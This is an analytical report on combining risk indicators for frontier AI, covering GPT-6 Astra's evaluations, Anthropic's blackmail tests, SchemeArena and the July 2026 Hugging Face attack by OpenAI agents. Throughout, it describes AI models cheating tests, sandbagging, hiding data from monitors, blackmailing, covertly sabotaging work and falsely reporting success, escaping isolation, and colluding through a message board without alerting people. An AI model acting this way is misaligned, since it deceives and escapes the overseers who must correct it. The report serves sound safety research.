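The assessment recommends pairing each risk indicator with an indicator of how well the safeguards work, rather than using a composite score. If a model's ability reaches a certain level, the safeguards must reach a matching level, and if they can't, the company must pause. Because the company sets this joint rule in advance, it keeps most of the advantages of a separate threshold. Good evidence also supports the assessment's advice to one developer to watch more than capability.

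A company that tracked only its models' capability would learn little about their propensity, which is how readily they do something harmful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured how often models cheated in cybersecurity tests without anyone prompting them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear link between these rates and capability, and attributed much of the difference to how developers train their models.

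Capability thresholds also apply to one model at a time, but researchers have found that models judged safe singly can complete harmful tasks together.

### What OpenAI knew about GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cyberattacks. It confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. No earlier OpenAI model had received this rating.

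The most direct evidence came from two attacks that OpenAI's security experts supervised without giving the model any hints. Astra took 29 hours to break into a widely used browser, but the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, Astra gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

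The outside evidence was less clear-cut. The security company Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. On the easy challenges, Astra's success rate was 63%, up from Sol's 14%, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Since the definition of Critical doesn't specify how many well-protected systems count as "many", two careful assessors could have reached different conclusions.

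OpenAI's own tests suggested that Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding agent and had an automated monitor look for misbehaviour. The monitor flagged 34 cases of severe misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test followed the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI gave the models extremely hard cybersecurity problems and planted an easier target, called a honeypot, outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the honeypot in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. (Two other OpenAI publications give 48% and 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol on what appears to be the same test, so even a single indicator can be awkward to check.)

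### Lower monitorability

Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on monitorability, which is how well overseers can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning and actions. OpenAI measures this by having a second model, the monitor, judge what the first one did. The score depends on both the share of bad behaviour the monitor recognises and the share of harmless behaviour it correctly passes, so a monitor can't score well by flagging everything. Astra's scores were generally lower both when the monitor saw only its reasoning and when the monitor saw everything.

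Astra scored higher when the monitor saw only its actions, but OpenAI attributes part of this improvement to Astra being worse at hiding what it did, though no less inclined to try. In one test, both models smuggled out the same confidential figures. GPT-5.6 Sol hid them in places such as acrostics and image captions, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments.

The largest differences between the models appeared when OpenAI told them to give wrong answers on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge, a practice called sandbagging, and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the models' reasoning caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time and Astra less than 11% of the time. AISI estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra can solve about half of the competition maths problems that take people 31 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol reaches that success rate only on problems that take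 people less than 4 minutes.

Some kinds of misbehaviour remain easy to detect. When OpenAI told Astra to attack the honeypot, a monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught every successful attack. Astra also failed to hide its reasoning on maths problems too difficult for it to solve without writing out the steps. The main concern is therefore misbehaviour that takes little reasoning and looks like an honest mistake.

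### Reading the results together

Lower monitorability makes the good results on behaviour less certain, because OpenAI relied on the models' reasoning to identify misbehaviour in the replayed tasks. If the monitor noticed severe misbehaviour by Astra only 47% as often as by GPT-5.6 Sol, the 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol would be consistent with no improvement. A detection gap that large seems unlikely, since severe misbehaviour is often visible in a model's actions. Astra also did better on tests that depend less on reading the models' reasoning. In simulated office work, for example, its rate of unintended harmful outcomes was 3.4%, compared with 18.8% for Sol.

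A harder problem is that Astra more often mentioned that it might be in a test, doing so in 9.6% of the replayed tasks compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned this, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. But a model that writes down less of its reasoning may also notice a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception, found awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of its samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

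Low capability scores become less certain too. Astra's self-improvement rating stayed below High, partly because it solved only 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research. That conclusion assumes the model wasn't sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. OpenAI admits that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably, although the models in its detection tests had been told to sandbag. A capability threshold can fail without warning if the model can choose its score, so overseers need to know the model's monitorability before they can trust any score below the threshold.

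AISI's results point in the opposite direction from OpenAI's behaviour tests. AISI placed models in simulations of hard cybersecurity tests in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. It recorded whether the models carried out supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people use. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5, which was tested in fewer runs, in none. In some runs, Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers.

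These rates count only completed attacks, so greater skill may explain part of the increase. AISI ran the tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. The wording of the task also mattered. In an earlier count published with the release, OpenAI reported that Astra took such actions in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

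Even with these reservations, two tests of whether models stay within their task ranked Astra and its predecessor in opposite orders. OpenAI says it did not design training exercises to match its honeypot test, but its training penalised cheating in general, and the effect of that training may not carry over to every situation. The disagreement between the tests is probably their most useful result for an overseer, and averaging them would have hidden it.

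OpenAI's main response to the Critical rating was to restrict access. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders, was to follow. With the default settings, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a working demonstration of an attack, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue.

Restrictions also block some harmless requests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, found that Astra's biological safeguards stopped 82.9% of the requests they should stop, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They also stopped 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

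The table gives GPT-5.6 Sol's results in brackets.

| Indicator | Result for Astra | Taken alone | Taken with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber ability | Critical | Strict safeguards are necessary | Even rare misbehaviour could do severe damage |
| OpenAI's honeypot test | 0% of runs (55.4%) | Better behaved than its predecessor | Less reassuring, because AISI's test gave the opposite ranking |
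| Sandbagging caught from reasoning | Under 11% (nearly 100%) | Harder to oversee | Low scores for ability and misbehaviour are less certain |
| AISI's simulated attacks | 29.2% of runs (6.3%) | More likely to go beyond its task | More serious in a model with Critical ability, though safeguards were off |
| Attack demonstrations completed | 2.4% by default, 92% with Daybreak Blue | Most users get little dangerous help | Less protection against attacks that no user requested |

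Astra's danger showed up in a single indicator, unlike cases in which every reading looks acceptable while danger builds up. The capability indicator approached its threshold, and OpenAI raised the alarm almost four weeks before the release. The company encrypted its copies of the model, extended monitoring to all internal work in which Astra used tools, and delayed parts of its development. Other evidence added to the urgency, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and Astra's early cyber results together as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards. But the capability threshold alone would have been enough to trigger a response.

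Considering the indicators together mattered more when OpenAI judged whether its safeguards were good enough, and it made the company more willing to release the model. OpenAI acknowledged that monitorability had fallen substantially but went ahead anyway, citing Astra's better behaviour in tests. Defenders of separate thresholds worry about this kind of offsetting. OpenAI's justification is also weaker than it looks, because the fall in monitorability makes some of those tests less reliable.

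A separate limit for monitorability would have made the decision harder to justify. OpenAI promises not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well, but it does not specify the limit. The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework lists sandbagging and undermining safeguards as subjects for research, but sets no thresholds for them. OpenAI could, for example, have required in advance that its monitors catch at least half of instructed sandbagging, a requirement Astra would have failed.

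### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

On 28 September, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users accurately what it had done. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests.

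A capability threshold could not have distinguished the two models, because OpenAI had already released a model at the highest capability level. The decision depended on indicators of propensity. Jain named two but gave no scores or limits, so it is unclear whether either alone would have been enough.

Overstepping instructions and failing to disclose it are worth considering together because users often rely on the model's own report to learn that it has overstepped. Suppose a model exceeds its scope in 2% of tasks and fails to admit it in a tenth of those cases. One task in 500 then includes an overstep that the user doesn't hear about. If both rates double, that figure quadruples to one in 125, but someone watching each indicator separately would see only that each had doubled.

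OpenAI also weighed these problems against an improvement. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up before finishing a difficult task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that, according to Jain, it is still difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Persistence and a tendency to exceed that scope may be partly the same trait, because an agent that tries to get around every obstacle will sometimes try to get around a safety restriction too. A benchmark that measures only finished tasks would record this behavior as progress.

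OpenAI kept the underlying model for later versions. It planned to find the cause of the problems and use further training that rewards the right behaviour, as Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* describes. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

The new model is rated Critical for cyberattacks and High for biology and chemistry, and it is OpenAI's first public model to reach High for self-improvement. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters because of these ratings. Each rating covers a single category, so none measures the risk from these abilities combined. For example, a model that can both speed up AI research and break into well-protected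 systems might be able to tamper with its successor's training, which would be much harder with only one of those abilities.

### Safety cases

Developers can combine evidence without a formula by writing a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where failures can kill people have long used them. The developer starts with a main claim, such as that releasing Astra to ordinary subscribers will not lead to severe cyber harm, and divides it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence that somebody can check.

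*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* distinguishes three common types of safety argument for frontier AI: the model can't do the dangerous thing (inability), safeguards would stop it (control), or the model is unlikely to try (alignment). Astra's Critical rating rules out an inability argument for cyberattacks, so a safety case for its release would have to depend on control and alignment.

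The control argument has some solid support. Four private companies tried to get past Astra's safeguards against misuse, and none found a method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. But the monitoring of Astra's own behaviour has gaps. It runs alongside the model's work, so harm can occur before it intervenes. The monitor also can't follow a whole task or pause it automatically when a customer uses an interface that doesn't link requests to one another. This matters because OpenAI expects some attackers to combine individually permissible steps across different sessions, accounts and products.

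An alert also has to lead to action in time. On 20 September an agent in training at OpenAI, a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra, got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI did not stop the training run until about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A safety case that assumed an immediate response would have been wrong, even though the monitor worked.

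The alignment argument depends on the honeypot test, the replayed tasks and similar results. Comparing it with the control argument shows that both rely partly on monitors that read Astra's reasoning. If that reasoning became uninformative, the evidence that Astra behaves well and the means of stopping it when it doesn't would weaken at the same time. Neither a list of separate test results nor a total score shows this shared weakness.

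A company can write a persuasive safety case for almost any decision it wants to make. That risk is smaller if the author states beforehand which results would refute each claim, and if outsiders can read the case. OpenAI prepared an internal report on Astra's safeguards and published only a summary, partly because some details could help attackers. A regulator or an independent reviewer could read the full version without making it public.

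AISI's early results show how this could have worked before the release. Suppose OpenAI had claimed that Astra doesn't attack outside systems during difficult security tests, and had agreed to withdraw the claim if outside testers saw such attacks in more than 1% of runs. AISI saw 60 attacks in 499 runs, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw it. OpenAI could then have made a narrower claim, limited to tasks whose instructions rule out internet access, where 2 attacks in 500 runs would have been within the limit. But it would have had to make sure that users' instructions included such a rule. AISI's later tests cast doubt on even the narrower claim, because in some of them Astra continued its attacks after being told explicitly that anything not listed was out of bounds.

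## Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests, which varied two conditions

OpenAI's tests of Astra compared whole models, so they provide little evidence about which circumstances lead a model to misbehave. An experimenter can find that out by varying the circumstances, as the AI developer Anthropic did in tests published in June 2025. In those tests, models handled email for a fictional company and could find reasons to act against it. Anthropic called the resulting behaviour agentic misalignment.

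The tests varied whether the model's assigned goal conflicted with the company's plans and whether the model learned from emails that the company was about to replace it. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says* describes misbehaviour by models that had harmless business goals but faced either existential threats or conflicting company directions. In the best-known scenario, a model could blackmail an executive, and Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that some models did so in up to 96% of runs.

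A peak rate of 96% doesn't show whether the two conditions interact, because the interaction formula requires the rates for all four combinations. Two studies from 2026 come closer to providing all four rates, but they tested other models.

### The same scenes with six open models

In *TrustMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) reran Anthropic's scenes on six models that anyone can download. They mainly wanted to know whether changing a model's internal activity alters how far it trusts its users, but they also ran every scene with the models unaltered. Besides the blackmail scene, they used one in which an outsider asks for confidential documents and one in which the model can cancel an emergency alert. The researchers count cancelling the alert as murder. They ran each version of a scene 25 times per model.

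The first figure in each cell is the rate of harmful action when the model faced replacement but had no assigned goal. The second is the rate when it also had an explicit goal.

| Model | Blackmail | Leaking documents | Cancelling the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 64% → 76% | 4% → 96% | 0% → 56% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 4% → 0% | 4% → 76% | 4% → 8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% → 0% | 0% → 80% | 16% → 32% |
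| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% → 0% | 12% → 44% | 24% → 56% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% → 0% | 0% → 20% | 0% → 8% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0% → 0% | 12% → 16% | 0% → 0% |

For the largest Qwen model, the threat alone led to blackmail in almost as many runs as the threat and the goal together (16 compared with 19), and the difference could easily be chance. The threat alone hardly ever led to leaking, but adding the goal raised the leaking rate by 92 percentage points for the largest Qwen model and by 80 for the largest Llama model.

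Calculating the interaction also requires knowing how much the goal would add without a threat, which the tests did not measure because every version of the scenes contained one. If the goal alone also added 92 points for Qwen, the interaction would be zero and the threat irrelevant. If the goal alone added nothing, the interaction would be the full 92 points. The results therefore show that a threat is not sufficient to make these models leak, but they do not show whether it is necessary. Both models leaked exactly as often when the company planned to restrict them as when it planned to replace them, so the kind of threat made no visible difference.

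### All four combinations in SchemeArena

Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) did test all four combinations in *SchemeArena*, using 400 invented work assignments and five AI agents. They measured scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal at odds with the assigned task. Their two conditions were similar to Anthropic's but not identical. The goal was usually self-serving, such as making the company dependent on the agent, and the pressure was often a warning that the company would stop using the agent if it failed.

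With neither pressure nor a goal, the agents schemed in 22% to 32% of runs. Pressure alone added 2.0 to 8.5 percentage points. A goal alone brought the rate to 81.2% for Qwen3-8B, 79.1% for Qwen3-32B, 75.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 74.4% for OpenAI's o1. According to Ruan and colleagues, adding pressure to a goal raised the rate little further.

The interaction formula can be rearranged as

I = (p11 − p10) − (p01 − p00)

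The interaction is the amount pressure adds on top of the goal, minus the amount it adds by itself. For Qwen3-8B, pressure could add at most 18.8 percentage points on top of the goal before the rate reached 100%, so the interaction can't exceed 18.8 − 2.0 = 16.8 points. For o1, the maximum is 25.6 − 2.0 = 23.6 points. The true values are probably far lower. If pressure added 2 points on top of the goal, the interaction would be between −6.5 and zero.

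This counts against the idea that overseers must read the two conditions together. In SchemeArena, someone who checked only whether an agent had a self-serving long-term goal would have found most of the danger. Even the leaking results would be hard to turn into a useful alarm. Most deployed agents have a goal in their instructions and companies replace models all the time, so an alarm for that pair would go off almost everywhere.

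Two features of SchemeArena may exaggerate the role of the goal or blur the differences. First, Ruan and colleagues kept an assignment only if at least one model schemed in it when given both a long-term goal and a light hint about pursuing it, which favours assignments where a goal matters. Second, they used an automated judge. In a sample that people had also labelled, the judge flagged all the scheming, and its accuracy and its precision (the share of flagged runs that were scheming) were both 83.03%. Taken at face value, these figures are possible only if the judge flagged every run in the sample. They therefore provide no evidence that it can identify a harmless run, and some of the 22% to 32% may be false alarms.

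A third condition, monitoring, increased scheming in two models, which overseers might not expect. When agents with a light hint learned that someone was watching their actions but not their reasoning, scheming rose from 70.9% to 76.5% for o1 and from 63.1% to 68.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Qwen models already schemed in about 99% of runs with a light hint, so their rates could hardly rise.

### Percentage points, ratios and odds

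The choice of scale, which mattered for smoking and asbestos, matters even more when rates are near 0% or 100%. The table shows three invented sets of rates for a goal and a threat. The ratio column is p11 × p00 / (p10 × p01), which equals 1 if the effects multiply. The last column gives the same ratio for odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

| Neither | Goal only | Threat only | Both | I, in points | Ratio | Odds |
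|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 8% | 40% | 24 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 1.8% | 11.9% | 11.9% | 50% | 28 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 50% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 98.2% | −28 | 0.63 | 1 |

In the first row, the goal multiplies the rate by five, the threat multiplies it by four, and the two together multiply it by twenty. The interaction is therefore 24 percentage points, but there is none on the ratio scale. In the other two rows, each condition multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and there is no interaction in the odds. In percentage points, however, the interaction is strongly positive for the model that rarely misbehaves without either condition, and equally negative for the model that already misbehaves half the time.

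Some evidence suggests that a model's choices do combine in this way. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 252 conflicts between a goal and a harm. They first had the model compare goals with goals and harms with harms, to estimate how important it treated each goal as being and how severe it treated each harm as being. Adding the two estimates on a log-odds scale explained 56% of the variation in conflicts left out of the fitting. Including an interaction between them raised this only to 59%.

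In the same study, an almost constant effect on log-odds can look like a strong interaction in percentages. Placing a conflict inside a fictional story lowered the model's log-odds of choosing harm by about 7.5. According to the fitted line, this would reduce a 50% chance of choosing harm to about 0.05%, but would reduce a chance above 99.9% (log-odds of 10) only to 97%.

Percentage points are still usually the better scale for deciding where to act. Guidelines for reporting medical studies took this view in 2007, according to Thompson and Zhao (2020) in *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction*. But an interaction measured in points at one starting rate may disappear or reverse at another, so it may not carry over to the next model. Knol and VanderWeele (2012) complain in *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction* that authors often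 give too little information to judge interaction on both scales. Publishing all four rates, with the number of runs for each, would solve most of this problem.

### Contrived scenes

Critics object that the scenarios are contrived and leave the model few realistic options. When an agent finds compromising material about an executive just as he is about to replace it, the situation could reasonably be taken for fiction. Some of the original researchers accept part of this criticism. In a follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) explain that they deliberately search for failures and often tailor details to the models they test. They therefore advise caution about the failure rates, and regard the cases as early warning signs that developers can study before giving agents more authority.

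The point of the blackmail exercise was to describe the risk to policymakers with results "visceral enough to land with people," according to a member of Anthropic's alignment team quoted by Willison (2026). One vivid case can do that, but it gives no reason to expect similar rates of blackmail in ordinary use.

Jaipersaud and Creager tested how much the setup matters by putting 94 of their conflicts into a simulated mailbox. The model took the harmful action in 45% of runs when the relevant messages were already open and the instructions stated that this action was the only way to save the goal. The rate fell to 25% when the model had to work that out from the open messages, and to 3% when it also had to find the messages.

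The last figure is less reassuring than it looks because in 84% of those runs, the model neither did the harm nor refused. Roughly one in six of the remaining runs ended in harm. A more capable model might find the messages more often, so the overall rate could rise even if it were no more willing to do harm. Someone who tracked only the overall rate would have no warning of this.

The form of the answer also mattered. In a single-prompt version of the same conflicts, the model chose harm in 48% of runs when it described its next step in a sentence and in 74% when it had to issue a command to a software tool. That is a larger change than pressure alone produced in SchemeArena.

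### Newer models

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original evaluation, whereas Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic credits changes to its safety training. If a model never does harm under any combination of conditions in a scene, the interaction there is zero, but the same conditions may interact differently in a scene where the model sometimes does harm.

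Lynch and colleagues looked for such scenes. In one of them, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment because it would remove a model's ability to report on itself. The project lead overrules the agent and restricts its right to post. The researchers ran this scene 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them, for example by replacing the experiment's data with zeros and then reporting a successful run. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did.

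Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6 placed holds or changed files without permission and told the team in 13 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 11. This is much easier to correct than sabotage, but the agent is still overriding the people in charge. Both models came after Haiku 4.5, so both have perfect scores on the blackmail evaluation. A perfect score in one scenario is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in another.

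### Belief about being tested as a third condition

As with Astra, suspicion of being tested complicates these results. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the scene might be an evaluation. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs (58%) and in 4 of the other 8 (50%). With so few runs, the margin of error on that difference is about 45 percentage points either way, so suspicion could have made sabotage much more or much less likely.

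*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a study of a July 2026 security incident at AISI, distinguishes two beliefs a model may have about being tested, which could have opposite effects. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would not do to real people, which would make its measured rate of misbehaviour too high. If it thinks someone is checking its alignment, it may behave better than usual, and the rate would be too low. The study found that most of the models, in a majority of their runs, considered whether internet services were simulated. They often called the services real in one part of a run and simulated in another, so a single label for each run would be crude.

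An experimenter can switch a threat on or off, but can only influence whether a model believes the scenario is real, and that belief may depend on the other conditions. Suppose a model does harm in 50% of runs it believes are real and 10% of runs it believes are tests, and a threat changes neither rate. If the threat makes the scenario look staged, and the share of runs the model believes are tests rises from 20% to 60%, the overall rate of harm falls from 42% to 26%, so the threat would appear to make the model safer.

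Sorting the runs by stated belief helps only partly, because the runs in which a model becomes suspicious may differ in other ways. Varying the clues at random would be better, for example by using realistic company files in half the runs and obviously invented ones in the other half. Some suspicion will remain even then. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do, so a model could reasonably guess that such an assignment is a test.

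### Testing ten conditions

Adding a third condition, clues about testing, to the goal and the threat gives eight combinations instead of four. With k conditions that are each on or off, there are 2^k combinations, called cells. An experiment that covers them all is a full factorial design. Ten conditions need 1,024 cells, or 25,600 runs per model at 25 runs per cell. Testing each condition alone, plus one cell with all of them off, would take only 11 cells but could not reveal an interaction.

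A fractional factorial design tests only a carefully chosen subset of the cells, which makes some effects impossible to tell apart. The table shows four of the eight cells for a goal, a threat and monitoring, with invented rates.

| Goal | Threat | Monitoring | Harmful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | On | 5% |
| On | Off | Off | 10% |
| Off | On | Off | 10% |
| On | On | On | 45% |

The average rate is 25% with monitoring and 10% without, so monitoring seems to add 15 points. But the same four rates would appear if monitoring did nothing and the goal and the threat had an interaction of 45 − 10 − 10 + 5 = 30 points. No analysis of these cells can distinguish the two explanations. (Ruan and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing runs that differed only in monitoring.)

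Larger designs have a milder form of the same problem. *Fractional factorial designs* describes a 16-cell design for five conditions, A to E, in which the interaction of B and C can't be separated from that of D and E. With a different choice of 16 cells, each pair's interaction would be inseparable only from the interaction of the other three conditions. MathWorks' *Fractional Factorial Designs* describes a design that tests seven conditions in eight cells instead of 128, but that design can't separate the effects of single conditions from the interactions of pairs, so it is unsuitable for finding compound hazards.

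For ten conditions, 128 well-chosen cells are enough to separate the effects of all 45 pairs from one another and from the effects of single conditions, provided that larger combinations have no effect of their own. At 13 runs per cell, the test would take 1,664 runs. Each of the four combinations of any two conditions would then have 416 runs, and the margin of error on the average interaction would be at most about 10 points. A single pair tested with 25 runs per cell has a margin of about 39 points when rates are near 50%. At the usual 5% significance level, about two of the 45 pairs would still appear to interact by chance, so the tester would have to repeat the tests on promising pairs.

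Experiment designs standardly assume that interactions among three or more conditions are negligible. *Fractional Factorial Designs for Experiments With Factors at Two and Three Levels* (Connor and Young, 1961) makes this assumption, and ReliaSoft's *Experiment Design and Analysis Reference* justifies it by the "sparsity of effects" principle that single conditions and small combinations usually matter most.

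AI agents provide at least one clear exception, which is data theft that requires access to private data, exposure to strangers' text and a way to send data out, all at once. Suppose a tester tries only four of the eight combinations of these conditions. One balanced half contains the combination with all three conditions and the three combinations with just one. The other half contains the combination with none and the three with two. A tester who picked the second half would see no leaks and might conclude that the agent was safe.

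The 128-cell design would expose the leaks, because it includes every combination of any four conditions, and all three dangerous conditions would be present together in 16 cells. The tester might not be able to tell which conditions were responsible, but could then run a full factorial on the suspected conditions, which takes only eight cells for three of them.

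## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

After a real incident, investigators can study only the combination of conditions that occurred, whereas an experimenter can switch conditions on and off. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nobody had told them to break in.

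Most of the evidence comes from two reports of 26 August. OpenAI wrote one, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could redact unpublished information. OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident were outside their scope, so the evidence on whether better monitoring would have caught the attack is mostly OpenAI's own. They had AI agents read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, and they expect some errors remain.

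### The test and the attack

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a given flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data, called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each in its own closed environment, and some had large enough budgets to run for days. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

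Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents with such tasks looked for another way to pass. On 8 July, some of these agents began leaving messages for one another in a shared internal service, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. The main message board received 1,188 messages from 53 agents in its first three hours. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

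Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce a correct flag without doing the task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully and stopped there, but hundreds of them spent days trying to fool the check they expected.

About 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined.

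Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One declined to take part, and a few held back from particular steps. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

### When each side noticed

The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face early on 11 July. The last column of the table counts from then.

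| Date | What people noticed | What they did | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no response | 6½ weeks before |
| 27 June | After an alert about network activity, OpenAI staff found ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue | 2 weeks before |
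| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI staff found that agents had gained administrator access to the shared service | They rebuilt the service, and tests resumed on 7 July | 5 days before |
| 13 July | Hugging Face found the intrusion and had cut off access by this date | It disclosed the incident on 16 July | 2 days after |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity inside the company | Staff began stopping the tests 5½ hours later | 8 days after |

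OpenAI had three warnings before the attack but none during it, and did not connect its own agents with the break-in until 20 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI, reports that the company found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the message board on 27 June. Yet when OpenAI repaired the shared service on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or what the agents' contact meant.

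### The contributing conditions

The two reports name at least seven conditions that contributed to the attack. OpenAI had not published limits for most of them, so whether each would have been considered acceptable is partly a matter of judgement.

| Condition | Who had measured or noticed it beforehand | Would it have passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | ExploitGym's developers put the share at 30–40%. OpenAI checked this claim after the attack | Yes, since such errors are hard to avoid in a benchmark |
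| Persistence and long runs | OpenAI chose both, but measured their link to message-board use afterwards | Yes, since OpenAI wanted persistent models |
| Cheating and probing of forbidden systems | OpenAI knew the general problem, but measured its rise during training afterwards | Unclear, since OpenAI announced firm limits only after the attack |
| Contact between agents | OpenAI staff saw it in May and June, but nobody measured how common it was | Not under the rules, but staff let the test continue |
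| Safeguards switched off | OpenAI did this on purpose, but measured the effect afterwards | Yes, since the test was meant to show a model's full ability |
| Isolation from the internet | OpenAI staff saw it fail in May | Not after a failure, but yes after the July repairs |
| Little monitoring of reasoning in research tests | OpenAI knew its monitors mainly covered internal coding work | Yes, since nobody had extended the requirement to such tests |

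Later measurements show how much some of these conditions mattered. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task.

OpenAI also reviewed one of the training runs that produced the research model. During that run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A limit on the overall rate would not have detected this increase.

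To measure the effect of the safeguards, OpenAI compared agents under test conditions with agents that had the standard instructions and software of its coding product. In preliminary experiments, the standard setup cut the agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task by more than 99%. Leaving this setup out of the tests was a reasonable way to measure ability, but it made isolating the agents much more important.

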